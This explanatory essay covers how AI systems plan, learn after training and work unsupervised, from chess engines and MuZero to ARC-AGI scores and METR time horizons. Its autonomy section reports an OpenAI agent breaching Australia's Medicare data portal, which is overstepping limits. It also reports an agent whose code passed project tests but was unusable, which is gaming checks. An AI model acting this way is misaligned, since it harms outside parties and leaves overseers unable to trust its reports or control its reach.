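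Deep Blue relied on speed. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) compares the 200 million positions it examined each second with about two for a human player. People wrote the function it used to evaluate positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the design that such programs share. They score a position with a weighted sum of features chosen by experts, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. This score is only reliable in quiet positions, so the programs play out any pending captures before scoring. They also have handwritten rules for which lines to examine more deeply, a book of openings and tables of solved endgames.

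AlphaZero, which Silver's team built, replaced all of this with one neural network. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, *p*, and an expected result, *v*, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. It learns from games against itself by reducing

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* × log *p*,

where *z* is the actual result and *π* is the share of the search that went to each move. The first part improves the evaluation. The second makes the network's first impression more like the conclusion it reached after searching, so the next search starts from better guesses.

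AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, then the leading handwritten program. It won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest. The two ran on very different hardware, so the score is a rough guide, but AlphaZero was clearly far better at selecting which positions to examine.

Even Stockfish has since largely replaced its handwritten evaluation with a small neural network, but it has kept its fast, specialised search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's *Elo rating* in April 2026 as 3652, compared with 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. A player rated 200 higher is expected to score about 76% of the points in a match. For chess alone, tailoring the search to the game therefore still helps.

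AlphaZero still needed the rules to work out what each move in its search would do. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, learned a substitute made of three functions:

- *s* = *h*(observations) turns what the agent has seen into an internal state.
- (*r*, *s*′) = *g*(*s*, *a*) predicts the reward and the next internal state after action *a*.
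- (*p*, *v*) = *f*(*s*) gives move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero.

Training scores the model only on its predictions of rewards, values and move probabilities, so its internal state need not resemble a chessboard and can omit anything that doesn't affect those predictions.

| Part of the design | Deep Blue | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Handwritten | Learned | Learned |
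| Choice of lines to examine | Handwritten | Learned | Learned |
| Openings and endgames | Stored | Learned through play | Learned through play |
| Effects of moves inside the search | Rules supplied | Rules supplied | Learned |
| Legal moves in the actual position | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Format of inputs and moves | For chess | Set for each game | Set for each game |

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also beat the best earlier model-free agent at 42 of 57 Atari video games, where AlphaZero's method lacked the rules it needs. The designers still had to define the reward and train a new network for each game, and the method did not cover games with hidden cards, such as poker.

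A learned model can be inaccurate, and more planning with a poor model mostly produces more detailed mistakes. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches up to 100 times as long as those it had trained with. In Atari games, the gains stopped at about 100 lines per decision, perhaps because its model of those games was less accurate. MuZero also played Atari well when it skipped the search and took the move-chooser's first suggestion, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute to the network having absorbed the benefits of search during training.

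### Strong chess without a search

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how far a network can absorb the results of planning in chess. They took positions from 10 million online games and used the engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave 15 billion examples. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict those estimates. To play, the transformer scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without considering the opponent's replies.

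The chess model with 270 million weights reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorizing positions, because nearly every game soon reaches one absent from the training data. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. The gap may exist because people resign lost positions sooner, because programs exploit tactical mistakes more effectively, or because the two groups' ratings aren't comparable.

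The team also ran other networks with and without a search of 400 lines per move.

| Network | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |

In the same tournament, the transformer was rated 2299 and Stockfish, its teacher, 2711. Search therefore added more than 400 rating points to networks that already played well, and a player with a lead of that size is expected to score over 90% of the available game points. The transformer also had trouble finishing won games. It evaluates each position independently, so it can alternate between two winning plans and complete neither. The team worked around this by consulting Stockfish when the top moves all looked completely winning.

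Stockfish did much of the planning in advance, when it labelled the positions in the training data. The labelling took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor, and the network learned a compressed version of the results. That much computation is worthwhile for anyone who will play millions of games under the same rules.

Fixed responses fare worse against search when the starting position or rules change. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a similar network to copy Stockfish's best moves and entered it in tournaments against five weakened search programs. It came third of six at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. It came last at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black must capture everything instead of giving checkmate.

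The network had still learned more than a set of replies. About 96% of its moves in Horde were legal, and it won 76 of its 250 games as Black. The comparison also favoured the search programs in one respect. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde, so the team used a version with the new goal built in, but there was no way to give the network that goal. A planner can adapt to a new goal only if someone can state the goal in a form it can use.

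### Planning inside an agent with no planner

Absorbed planning could mean that the network has learned many good habits or that it has learned to look ahead internally. Bush and colleagues looked for this kind of lookahead in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning, and its designers gave it neither a simulator nor a search procedure, but its recurrent network runs three rounds of internal computation before each action.

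The team trained simple probes to predict, from the activity for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did much better than similar ones given only the board. Together, the predictions from the agent's activity formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when the original one was blocked.

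To check that the agent used these routes, the researchers altered its activity to favour a longer route over the shorter one it would normally take. In the network's final layer, this worked in 98.8% of trials for the agent's own path and 80.6% for a box's path, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random changes of similar size. The routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, which allowed 15 extra rounds of computation.

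This is strong evidence of planning by the three conditions that Bush and colleagues set, enough to conclude that training had built a planner into this agent's weights. It doesn't show whether the chess transformer plans. Sokoban rewards looking ahead, and the agent's grid-shaped memory and repeated rounds of computation suit the task well. The team also found signs of planning in a second type of network and a second game, but it is still unknown whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

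### Reasoning in language models

Each of these planners works in only one game or one kind of puzzle. A language model can work through almost any problem it can describe, by writing out intermediate steps before its answer. Asked about the Sunday meeting, it might write that 19 °C needs three hours of heating, that only two cheap hours remain, and that the total is therefore €10. The same network proposes the steps, predicts their results and detects errors, so nobody has to build a search procedure or an evaluation function specifically for heating.

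Writing out intermediate steps helps because a network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A ten-token answer allows ten passes through the network, while 5,000 tokens of working allow 5,000, and each pass can use the tokens that earlier passes produced.

Developers strengthen this ability with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In one common method, the model writes eight solutions to a problem, and a checker gives each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. If two are correct, the average is 0.25. Training then makes every token in the correct solutions more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and every token in the others less likely, in proportion to 0.25. The checker scores only the final answer, so habits such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach become more common if they lead to more correct answers. Bush and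 colleagues compare their agent's changes of route with the self-correction that appeared in DeepSeek-R1 after such training.

Using more computation when the model is in use can improve accuracy. For example, the model can make several attempts at a problem if a checker can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt is independent and has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 19% for four attempts, 56% for 16 and 96% for 64.

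Measured gains are usually smaller, because attempts by one model tend to share mistakes. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it reported 74% on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers gave 83%, and using a learned scorer to choose among 1,000 gave 93%. That exam is now too easy for the strongest models, but each further gain typically requires multiplying the computation.

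### Where more thinking stops helping

Voting among answers works only if the correct answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, adding more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. A checker removes this problem for a proof or a computer program. There is no such checker for whether a new office layout will please the staff, and a learned scorer used instead can reward answers that merely look good.

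Sixty-four attempts take 64 times as much computation as one. Writing steps in sequence also takes time. At 50 tokens a second, 5,000 tokens take 100 seconds, which is acceptable for planning tomorrow's heating but far too slow for closing a safety valve. General systems can also be less efficient than narrow ones. A chess engine examines thousands of positions in the time a language model takes to describe one, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported no known language model that had reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words as of April 2026.

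Better training can make planning faster on familiar kinds of problem, but no method can make it fast on every problem. Suppose a boiler has 30 on-off switches and starts only with one combination, chosen at random, and a wrong setting gives no hint of how close it was. Any method must try half of the 2^30 (about a billion) combinations on average, which takes about 17 years at one per second. Experience with other boilers doesn't help, and a perfect simulator only makes each trial faster.

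A problem can be hard even when no information is hidden. In Sokoban, the player sees the whole board and the rules fit in a paragraph, yet deciding whether a level has a solution is *PSPACE-complete* when boards can be any size. A fast method for deciding this would also give a fast method for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Almost all computer scientists believe that no such method exists. An agent can still do well on the levels people play, as the one that Bush and colleagues studied does, because those levels have regularities it can learn. On a level without them, it must search for longer or risk pushing a box into a corner.

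## Learning new tasks after training

An agent that solves one Sokoban level by searching gets little help with the next unless it retains something from the search. Single-purpose tools rarely need to retain anything. A thermostat's task never changes, and when spammers change tactics, the makers of a spam filter can retrain it on recent mail and freeze it again, because they know what kind of thing it needs to learn. The makers of a general agent can't know this in advance. For example, the owner of an office building may tell the agent running it that the top floor is now a recording studio, that the fans there must stay off during sessions, and that the session times are in a booking sheet with an unfamiliar format.

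The agent can hold such information in its input, in an external memory or in its weights.

| Where it goes | What changes | How long it lasts | In the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Only the text the network reads | Until the input is cleared | The owner pastes in three bookings and explains them |
| External memory | Files outside the network | Until someone deletes them | The agent writes "studio fans off during sessions" in a file and reads it each morning |
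| Weights | The network itself | Until later training overwrites it | The developer trains the model on a year of bookings |

### Copying a pattern from the input

*In-context learning* means picking up a task from examples or instructions in the input, with no change to the weights. In a transformer, it depends on *attention*, the operation that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query (what to look for), a key (what to match against) and a value (what to copy). The head scores each token so far by taking the dot product of its key with the current token's query, then converts the scores into shares proportional to exp(score). Its output is the sum of the values, weighted by these shares.

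Researchers at Anthropic described in 2021 and 2022 how two heads in different layers can continue a repeated pattern. They called the later one an *induction head*. Suppose the input lists room codes and the wing each room is in, and each item is one token:

K7 east R2 west K7

The next token should be "east".

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and adds a record of that token to the encoding. The encoding of "east" now includes "came after K7", and that of "west" includes "came after R2".
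2. At the final K7, the induction head's query matches any position marked "came after K7". Say that "east" scores 4 and the other four positions score 0.
3. Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(0) is 1, "east" gets 54.6/58.6 of the attention, or 93%. The others get less than 2% each.
4. The head copies the value from that position, which makes "east" more likely as the next token.

The mechanism doesn't depend on what K7 means, so it works for codes that never appeared in training. Attention heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones can continue looser patterns, such as a list of words with their translations.

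The Anthropic team found that small networks suddenly became better at using earlier text when induction heads formed during training, and that switching these heads off removed much of the ability. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2025 that learning from a few examples depends more on another kind of head, especially in larger models. These heads encode the task itself, such as "give the opposite", and many were induction heads earlier in training. Copying is therefore the best understood part of in-context learning, but probably a small part of what the largest models do.

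### What more examples can't fix

In-context learning lasts only as long as the text stays in the input, and long inputs take a lot of computation because ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. A year's log from an office is 365 times as long as a day's, but reading it takes about 133,000 times as many comparisons. Developers can use approximations that need less computation but may miss details.

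In-context learning also has a limit that more text can't remove, because with frozen weights an example is just more input to the same fixed function. Dalla Riva concludes that, for networks that merge situations, in-context learning doesn't enlarge the set of situations a model can tell apart, whereas training the model for the new task changes the encoding.

Suppose the office agent's network encodes the harmless hum of a boiler and the rattle of a failing pump identically. The owner supplies ten hums labelled "ignore" and ten rattles labelled "call an engineer". To the network, these are 20 copies of one sound with contradictory labels, so it can only guess about the next recording. Adding a vibration reading might help, if the network distinguishes the boiler's vibrations from the pump's. The limit applies only when the network loses the difference in every available kind of input, and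 nobody seems to have measured how often that happens in large models.

### Notes and summaries

An external memory eases the problem of context length. The agent writes notes, and a search program later adds the ones closest in meaning to the current request to the agent's input. *Compaction*, a related method, replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. Both methods still rely on the network learning in context, but they add a step that selects what the context contains.

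An agent's written memory goes wrong when the agent chooses what to record, because it must choose before it knows what will matter. If it notes "fans off during sessions" and omits "top floor only", it may turn off ventilation in the whole building a week later. A false note can also persist for months, since the agent may have no other record to check it against.

### Why new training overwrites old skills

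Changing the weights avoids rereading, but it can erase what the network learned earlier, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. When the one-weight heat forecaster is trained on building A alone, its weight settles at 30, which correctly forecasts 300 kWh on a cold day. If training then continues on building B alone, the weight falls to 25 and the forecast for A drops to 250 kWh. The loss contained only B's records, so nothing in the procedure kept the weight at 30.

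The simplest remedy for forgetting is *replay*, which mixes stored examples of old tasks with the new ones. The loss then covers both old and new tasks, and training can find weights that work for both if the network has enough capacity. Replay takes extra storage and computation, and it requires the old data, which a company adapting someone else's model usually doesn't have.

Another remedy protects the weights that old tasks depend on. DeepMind's *elastic weight consolidation* (2017) adds a penalty:

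loss = new-task loss + *λ* × Σ *F*_*i* × (*w*_*i* − *w*_*i*\*)².

Here *w*_*i*\* is the value of weight *i* after the old task, *F*_*i* estimates how sharply the old task's loss rises when that weight changes, and *λ* sets the strength of the protection. If one weight has an *F* of 100 and another an *F* of 1, changing the first by 0.5 adds a penalty of 25*λ*, while the same change to the second adds 0.25*λ*. Training therefore changes the second weight instead where possible. After many tasks, few unimportant weights are left.

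The third approach freezes the old weights and adds new ones for the new task, like the extra weight that let the forecaster serve both buildings. This fully preserves performance on the old task, but the system must identify which task it is doing, and it grows with each task added.

In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues showed that how much a language model forgets when it learns new facts can depend heavily on which parts of it are trained. They taught a model new facts in several ways, then retested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights and by 71% when they trained only a small added module, presumably because the module was active for the old questions too. The score fell by 11% when they changed only the memory slots that the new facts used much more than ordinary text did, and the model learned just as many new facts.

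Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training a model to imitate fixed answers, apparently because it strengthens answers the model already sometimes gives and so changes its behaviour less. In January 2026 Shenfeld's group used in-context learning to guide weight changes. A copy of the model with a demonstration in its input taught a copy without one, which learned several skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones. These experiments involved only a handful of tasks, far fewer than a model would encounter in years of daily use.

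No developer of a leading general model seems to have released one whose weights change as an individual uses it. The "memory" in commercial chatbots is stored text that the service puts back into the input. Developers do train later versions on users' conversations, and some companies with narrower products do this quickly. In September 2025 the company behind Cursor, a programming tool, described training its code-completion model on which suggestions users accepted and releasing new versions throughout the day. Those versions go to everyone, however, so the model doesn't learn one user's habits. Developers have reason to be cautious about going further, because every change of weights could invalidate earlier safety tests, and one customer's private data could surface in another's answers.

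### Tests of adaptation

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests try to measure how efficiently a system learns, rather than what it already knows, by giving every task its own rule.

| Test | What the system receives | What it must do | Typical human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | A few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change | Infer the rule and apply it to a new grid | 30 seconds |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same format | Combine several rules, or work out what a symbol stands for | 5 minutes |
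| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | A game on a 64 × 64 grid, with no instructions | Discover the controls and the goal, then win in few moves | 8 minutes |

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow until models began to reason at length. Scores rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public puzzles, scored 75.7%. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%, at about $4,500 per task. A year later, GPT-5.2 did about as well for $12 per task, largely because it made fewer attempts in parallel.

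Scores fell again with ARC-AGI-2. In a mid-2025 comparison by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, Claude Opus 4 scored highest, with 8.6% at $1.93 a task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a winning score of 24% at $0.20 a task in that year's competition, which requires small systems that run offline. The winner in December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%.

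ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency as well as success. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the score for a level, apart from a small bonus for beating the human baseline, as

(human moves / system's moves)²,

and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a system that finishes them all in twice the human number of moves scores 25%. One that plays the first three as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores 40%. A low score can therefore mean slow play as well as failure.

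People can solve 100% of the games in the sense that at least two of ten testers finished each one. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games.

The launch scores in March 2026 were below 1%, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found little change in May. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported very different results. Faisal (2026) gives the December results in *ARC Prize 2026*.

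| 2026 | Model | Keeping only its own notes | Keeping its reasoning too |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra now learns these games in fewer moves than most people, but at many times the cost. With its reasoning kept, it cost $18,817 to run on all 55 games, or about $342 a game. Human testers earned $115 to $140 for a session in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to less than $21 a game.

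### The same weights with a better memory

The gap between the last two columns is the clearest evidence on external memory, because the weights are the same in both. OpenAI had found a similar gap in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official test program discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It scored 13.3% on the public games. When its reasoning was kept and old messages were summarised, it scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much.

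OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize later found an even larger effect. At the same level of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 54.8% to 99.9%, and the total cost fell by more than half. ARC Prize also observed that the model adapted by writing down the rules of each game as logical statements, in a shorthand it had made up, and planning with them. These statements formed the kind of world model a planner needs, built during the game and held entirely in text.

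Agents can also learn a good deal about a new task just by keeping written files. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes agents built on an open model that ran on a single graphics card without internet access. The agents tested guesses about a game with short bursts of moves, then recorded which rules they had confirmed, which they had ruled out, and any scripts worth reusing. They scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without training any weights on the test games.

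Changing the weights also works, at least on the grid puzzles. *Test-time training* adjusts a network's weights on a puzzle's own examples before the network answers. It raised the best competition score on ARC-AGI-1 to 53.5% in 2024. Vakde went further in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on the public puzzles and the examples supplied with the test puzzles. It scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Forgetting isn't a problem for these systems because nobody needs the network for anything else afterwards.

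Some of these scores may also reflect practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 used the correct colours for an older test's number codes, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test. The foundation suspects that developers have trained models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of similar puzzles. The private ARC-AGI-3 games differ from the public ones by design, which makes such training harder, but a developer could still produce thousands of games of the same general type.

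Help from people can distort the scores as well. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with software that a team at Duke University had developed using other games. On a second game, it scored 0% with or without the software. So the model could read the grid and make legal moves but lacked a strategy, which the software supplied for only some games.

A controlled study by DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team in 2023 gives clearer evidence of where the ability to adapt comes from. The team used reinforcement learning to train agents in simulated three-dimensional worlds, where objects combined according to hidden rules. An agent had several tries at each task and kept its memory between them, but its weights stayed fixed during testing. On tasks it had never seen, it experimented in early tries and used what it found in later ones, improving within minutes, about as fast as people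 did. When the team varied one factor at a time, agents adapted better with larger networks, longer memories and a larger pool of training tasks. Because all the tasks came from one generator, the study provides little evidence about how agents would handle very different tasks. It shows, however, that fixed weights can contain a general procedure for learning, and that broad training improves that procedure.

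### Is long-term memory the missing part?

Hendrycks and colleagues call long-term memory storage a critical deficit of current systems, and it was the only domain in which GPT-5 scored zero. It includes recalling the gist of a story, repeating a procedure when given its name, and applying a person's corrections later without a reminder. A system that keeps good notes could plausibly do all three. The ARC-AGI-3 results also make it hard to argue that a model with frozen weights can't really learn anything new.

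Those games are a favourable case, though, because a person finishes one in minutes, its rules fit on a page, and nothing learned in one game is needed in the next. An engineer who has looked after the same boilers for ten years knows things she couldn't put in notes, such as how a pump sounds a month before it fails. Stored recordings won't help either if the network can't tell the sounds apart. Even when knowledge can be written down, notes were a poor substitute for the full record of reasoning in most of the ARC Prize comparisons, and a full record of ten years is too long to keep in an input.

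The reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, that better notes and longer inputs will do much of what long-term memory does for a person, seems mostly right for office work that people already hand over to one another in writing. It is weaker for perception, manual skill and anything that takes thousands of small experiences to learn. A useful test would put two agents in charge of the same building for a year, both with notes but only one with weights that change, and compare how well each handled its hundredth repair.

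## Making decisions without supervision

An agent that ran an office building for a year would make most of its decisions while nobody was watching. Whether the owner can safely allow this depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and on their consequences.

### Four functions and ten levels

Engineers faced this problem in cockpits and power stations long before language models existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each one fully, partly or not at all.

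| Function | Thermostat | Demand forecaster | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, and the agent chooses where to look |
| Analysing it | Compares one number with two limits | Automatic | Automatic |
| Deciding | Automatic, by a written rule | The manager | Automatic for most steps |
| Acting | Automatic | The manager | Automatic, except for spending money |

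The deciding function has an older ten-level scale, which Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for undersea robots. At level 4 the machine suggests an action. At level 5 it carries out the action if a person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then reports, and at level 10 it acts and ignores people. The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters a great deal when nobody is there to respond. If the manager is on holiday when gas gets cheap, a level 5 agent buys nothing, while a level 6 agent buys the gas once the time to object runs out.

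Parasuraman and colleagues chose between levels of automation mainly by the effect on the people involved, including their workload, their understanding of the situation, their overtrust in the machine and their loss of skill. Reliability and the consequences of a bad decision were secondary criteria. When nobody is present, those two criteria matter most, at least until somebody has to take over.

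### Why a thermostat needs no supervisor

A thermostat reads one number and has two outputs, on and off, so an engineer can list nearly everything that could go wrong and add a safeguard for each failure.

| Failure | Result | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor stuck on a low reading | The boiler never stops | A cut-out that stops the boiler when its water gets too hot |
| Sensor stuck on a high reading | The rooms freeze | A separate frost alarm |
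| Switch stuck | Either of these | The same two devices |

The learned forecaster is almost as easy to contain, even though nobody can interpret its weights. Its output is a single number, so a few lines of ordinary code can reject any forecast far outside the range of past demand.

Nobody can draw up such a table for the general agent, because its inputs include any email or web page and its outputs include any text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible messages of 20 tokens. Whether a message does harm also depends on the circumstances. For example, "drain the pipes" may be a sensible order for an empty building but a terrible one for an occupied building in January.

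The owner can still limit what the agent can reach. The boiler's cut-out works the same way whatever controls the boiler, and a bank can cap the agent's spending at €200 a week. These limits don't cover the advice the agent gives, or what it does on other people's computers, which a thermostat's designer never has to consider. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

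### Errors over many steps

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*^*n*.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A task ten times as long needs one-tenth the error rate to have the same chance of success. An agent that seems excellent in a short demonstration can therefore be useless over a month.

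One failure often doesn't ruin the whole task. The simulated wheat field needed 964 model calls, so even 99.9% success per call would give only a 38% chance of a season with no mistakes. But a crop can survive one badly timed watering, and the agents in the simulation still did well.

Noticing mistakes helps as much as making fewer of them. If an agent catches and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, a failure rate of 1% per step becomes 0.1%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

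### How METR measures long tasks

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that an agent can complete. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning or computer security. Skilled professionals first attempt each task, and METR records how long they take. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

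A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are. It doesn't measure how long an agent can safely run alone, though people often read it that way. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times also come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new employee than for an engineer who already knows the project.

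*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. The revised version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR then ran short of hard tasks and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published new results in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a test.

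### Why the 80% horizon is so short

No owner would leave a building to an agent that fails half the time, so the horizon at 80% reliability is more useful here. The simplest assumption is that each further hour of work brings the same risk of failure, *λ*. The chance of success on a task of *t* hours is then

exp(−*λt*),

which falls to 80% at 0.223/*λ* hours and to 50% at 0.693/*λ*. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon.

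The measured 80% horizons are much shorter than a constant risk would predict. The first three columns of this table use the values in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the last gives the predicted 80% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Prediction from constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 114 minutes |
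| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 232 minutes |

Agents fail on short tasks more often than a constant risk of failure would predict, given how well they do on long ones, probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, on which GPT-5 succeeds about half the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would be expected to succeed in all six tries on only one task in 64.

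A mixture like this widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If half of all tasks carry ten times the risk per hour of the other half, the 50% horizon is 4.1 times the 80% horizon instead of 3.1 times. With a hundredfold difference, it is 6.8 times. The ratios for the first two models in the table, 6.0 and 5.4, fall between these values, while the ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 is higher than both, at 10.3.

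An agent that consistently succeeds at some kinds of work and fails at others is easier to use than one that fails at random, because its owner can find out which jobs it can do, though only by trying them.

Human time is also an inconsistent measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take thirty. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. For software tasks, I would trust the trend more than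 any single horizon value.

Unattended work may need 99% reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. If the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, the 99% horizon would be 1/69 of the 50% horizon, or 35 minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The gaps in the table suggest the true figure is lower.

### Keeping the goal and checking the work

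A thermostat's goal is built into its two limits, but an agent keeps its goal as text among thousands of other lines. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) lists temporal coherence, or consistency of memory, context and intent over time, as one of five things that make a system an agent. An agent can lose instructions when it summarizes its memory. If each nightly summary has a 99% chance of preserving "ask before spending money", the instruction has a 74% chance of surviving 30 nights. A simple remedy is to keep the owner's instructions in a separate file that the agent rereads in full and can't edit.

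Checking an agent's work is difficult because the work can pass a test without doing the job. In August 2025, METR (2025) gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet real requests from software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but when reviewers read a sample of its changes, they found none that the project could accept without further work. That model is now old, and the problem now arises in harder work. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Faisal reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

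In the building, the best checks are often physical. An agent that has ordered a repair can check whether the room got warmer, which is better evidence than the engineer's invoice or its own note that the job is done.

An agent can undo some mistakes but not others. A wrong temperature setting causes an hour of discomfort, but a deleted maintenance log or a cancelled gas contract may be impossible to restore. A careful agent therefore copies a file before changing it, tries a new schedule on one floor before applying it to the whole building, and leaves irreversible steps until last. Replanning after every step, as in model predictive control, corrects small errors but can't recover deleted data.

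### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

All of this assumes that the agent can tell when something is wrong, and a network's own confidence is a poor guide. In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel fed random noise to a network that had learned to read handwritten digits. The network could only choose among the ten digits, with no option for "not a digit", and it gave its choice a probability of 91%.

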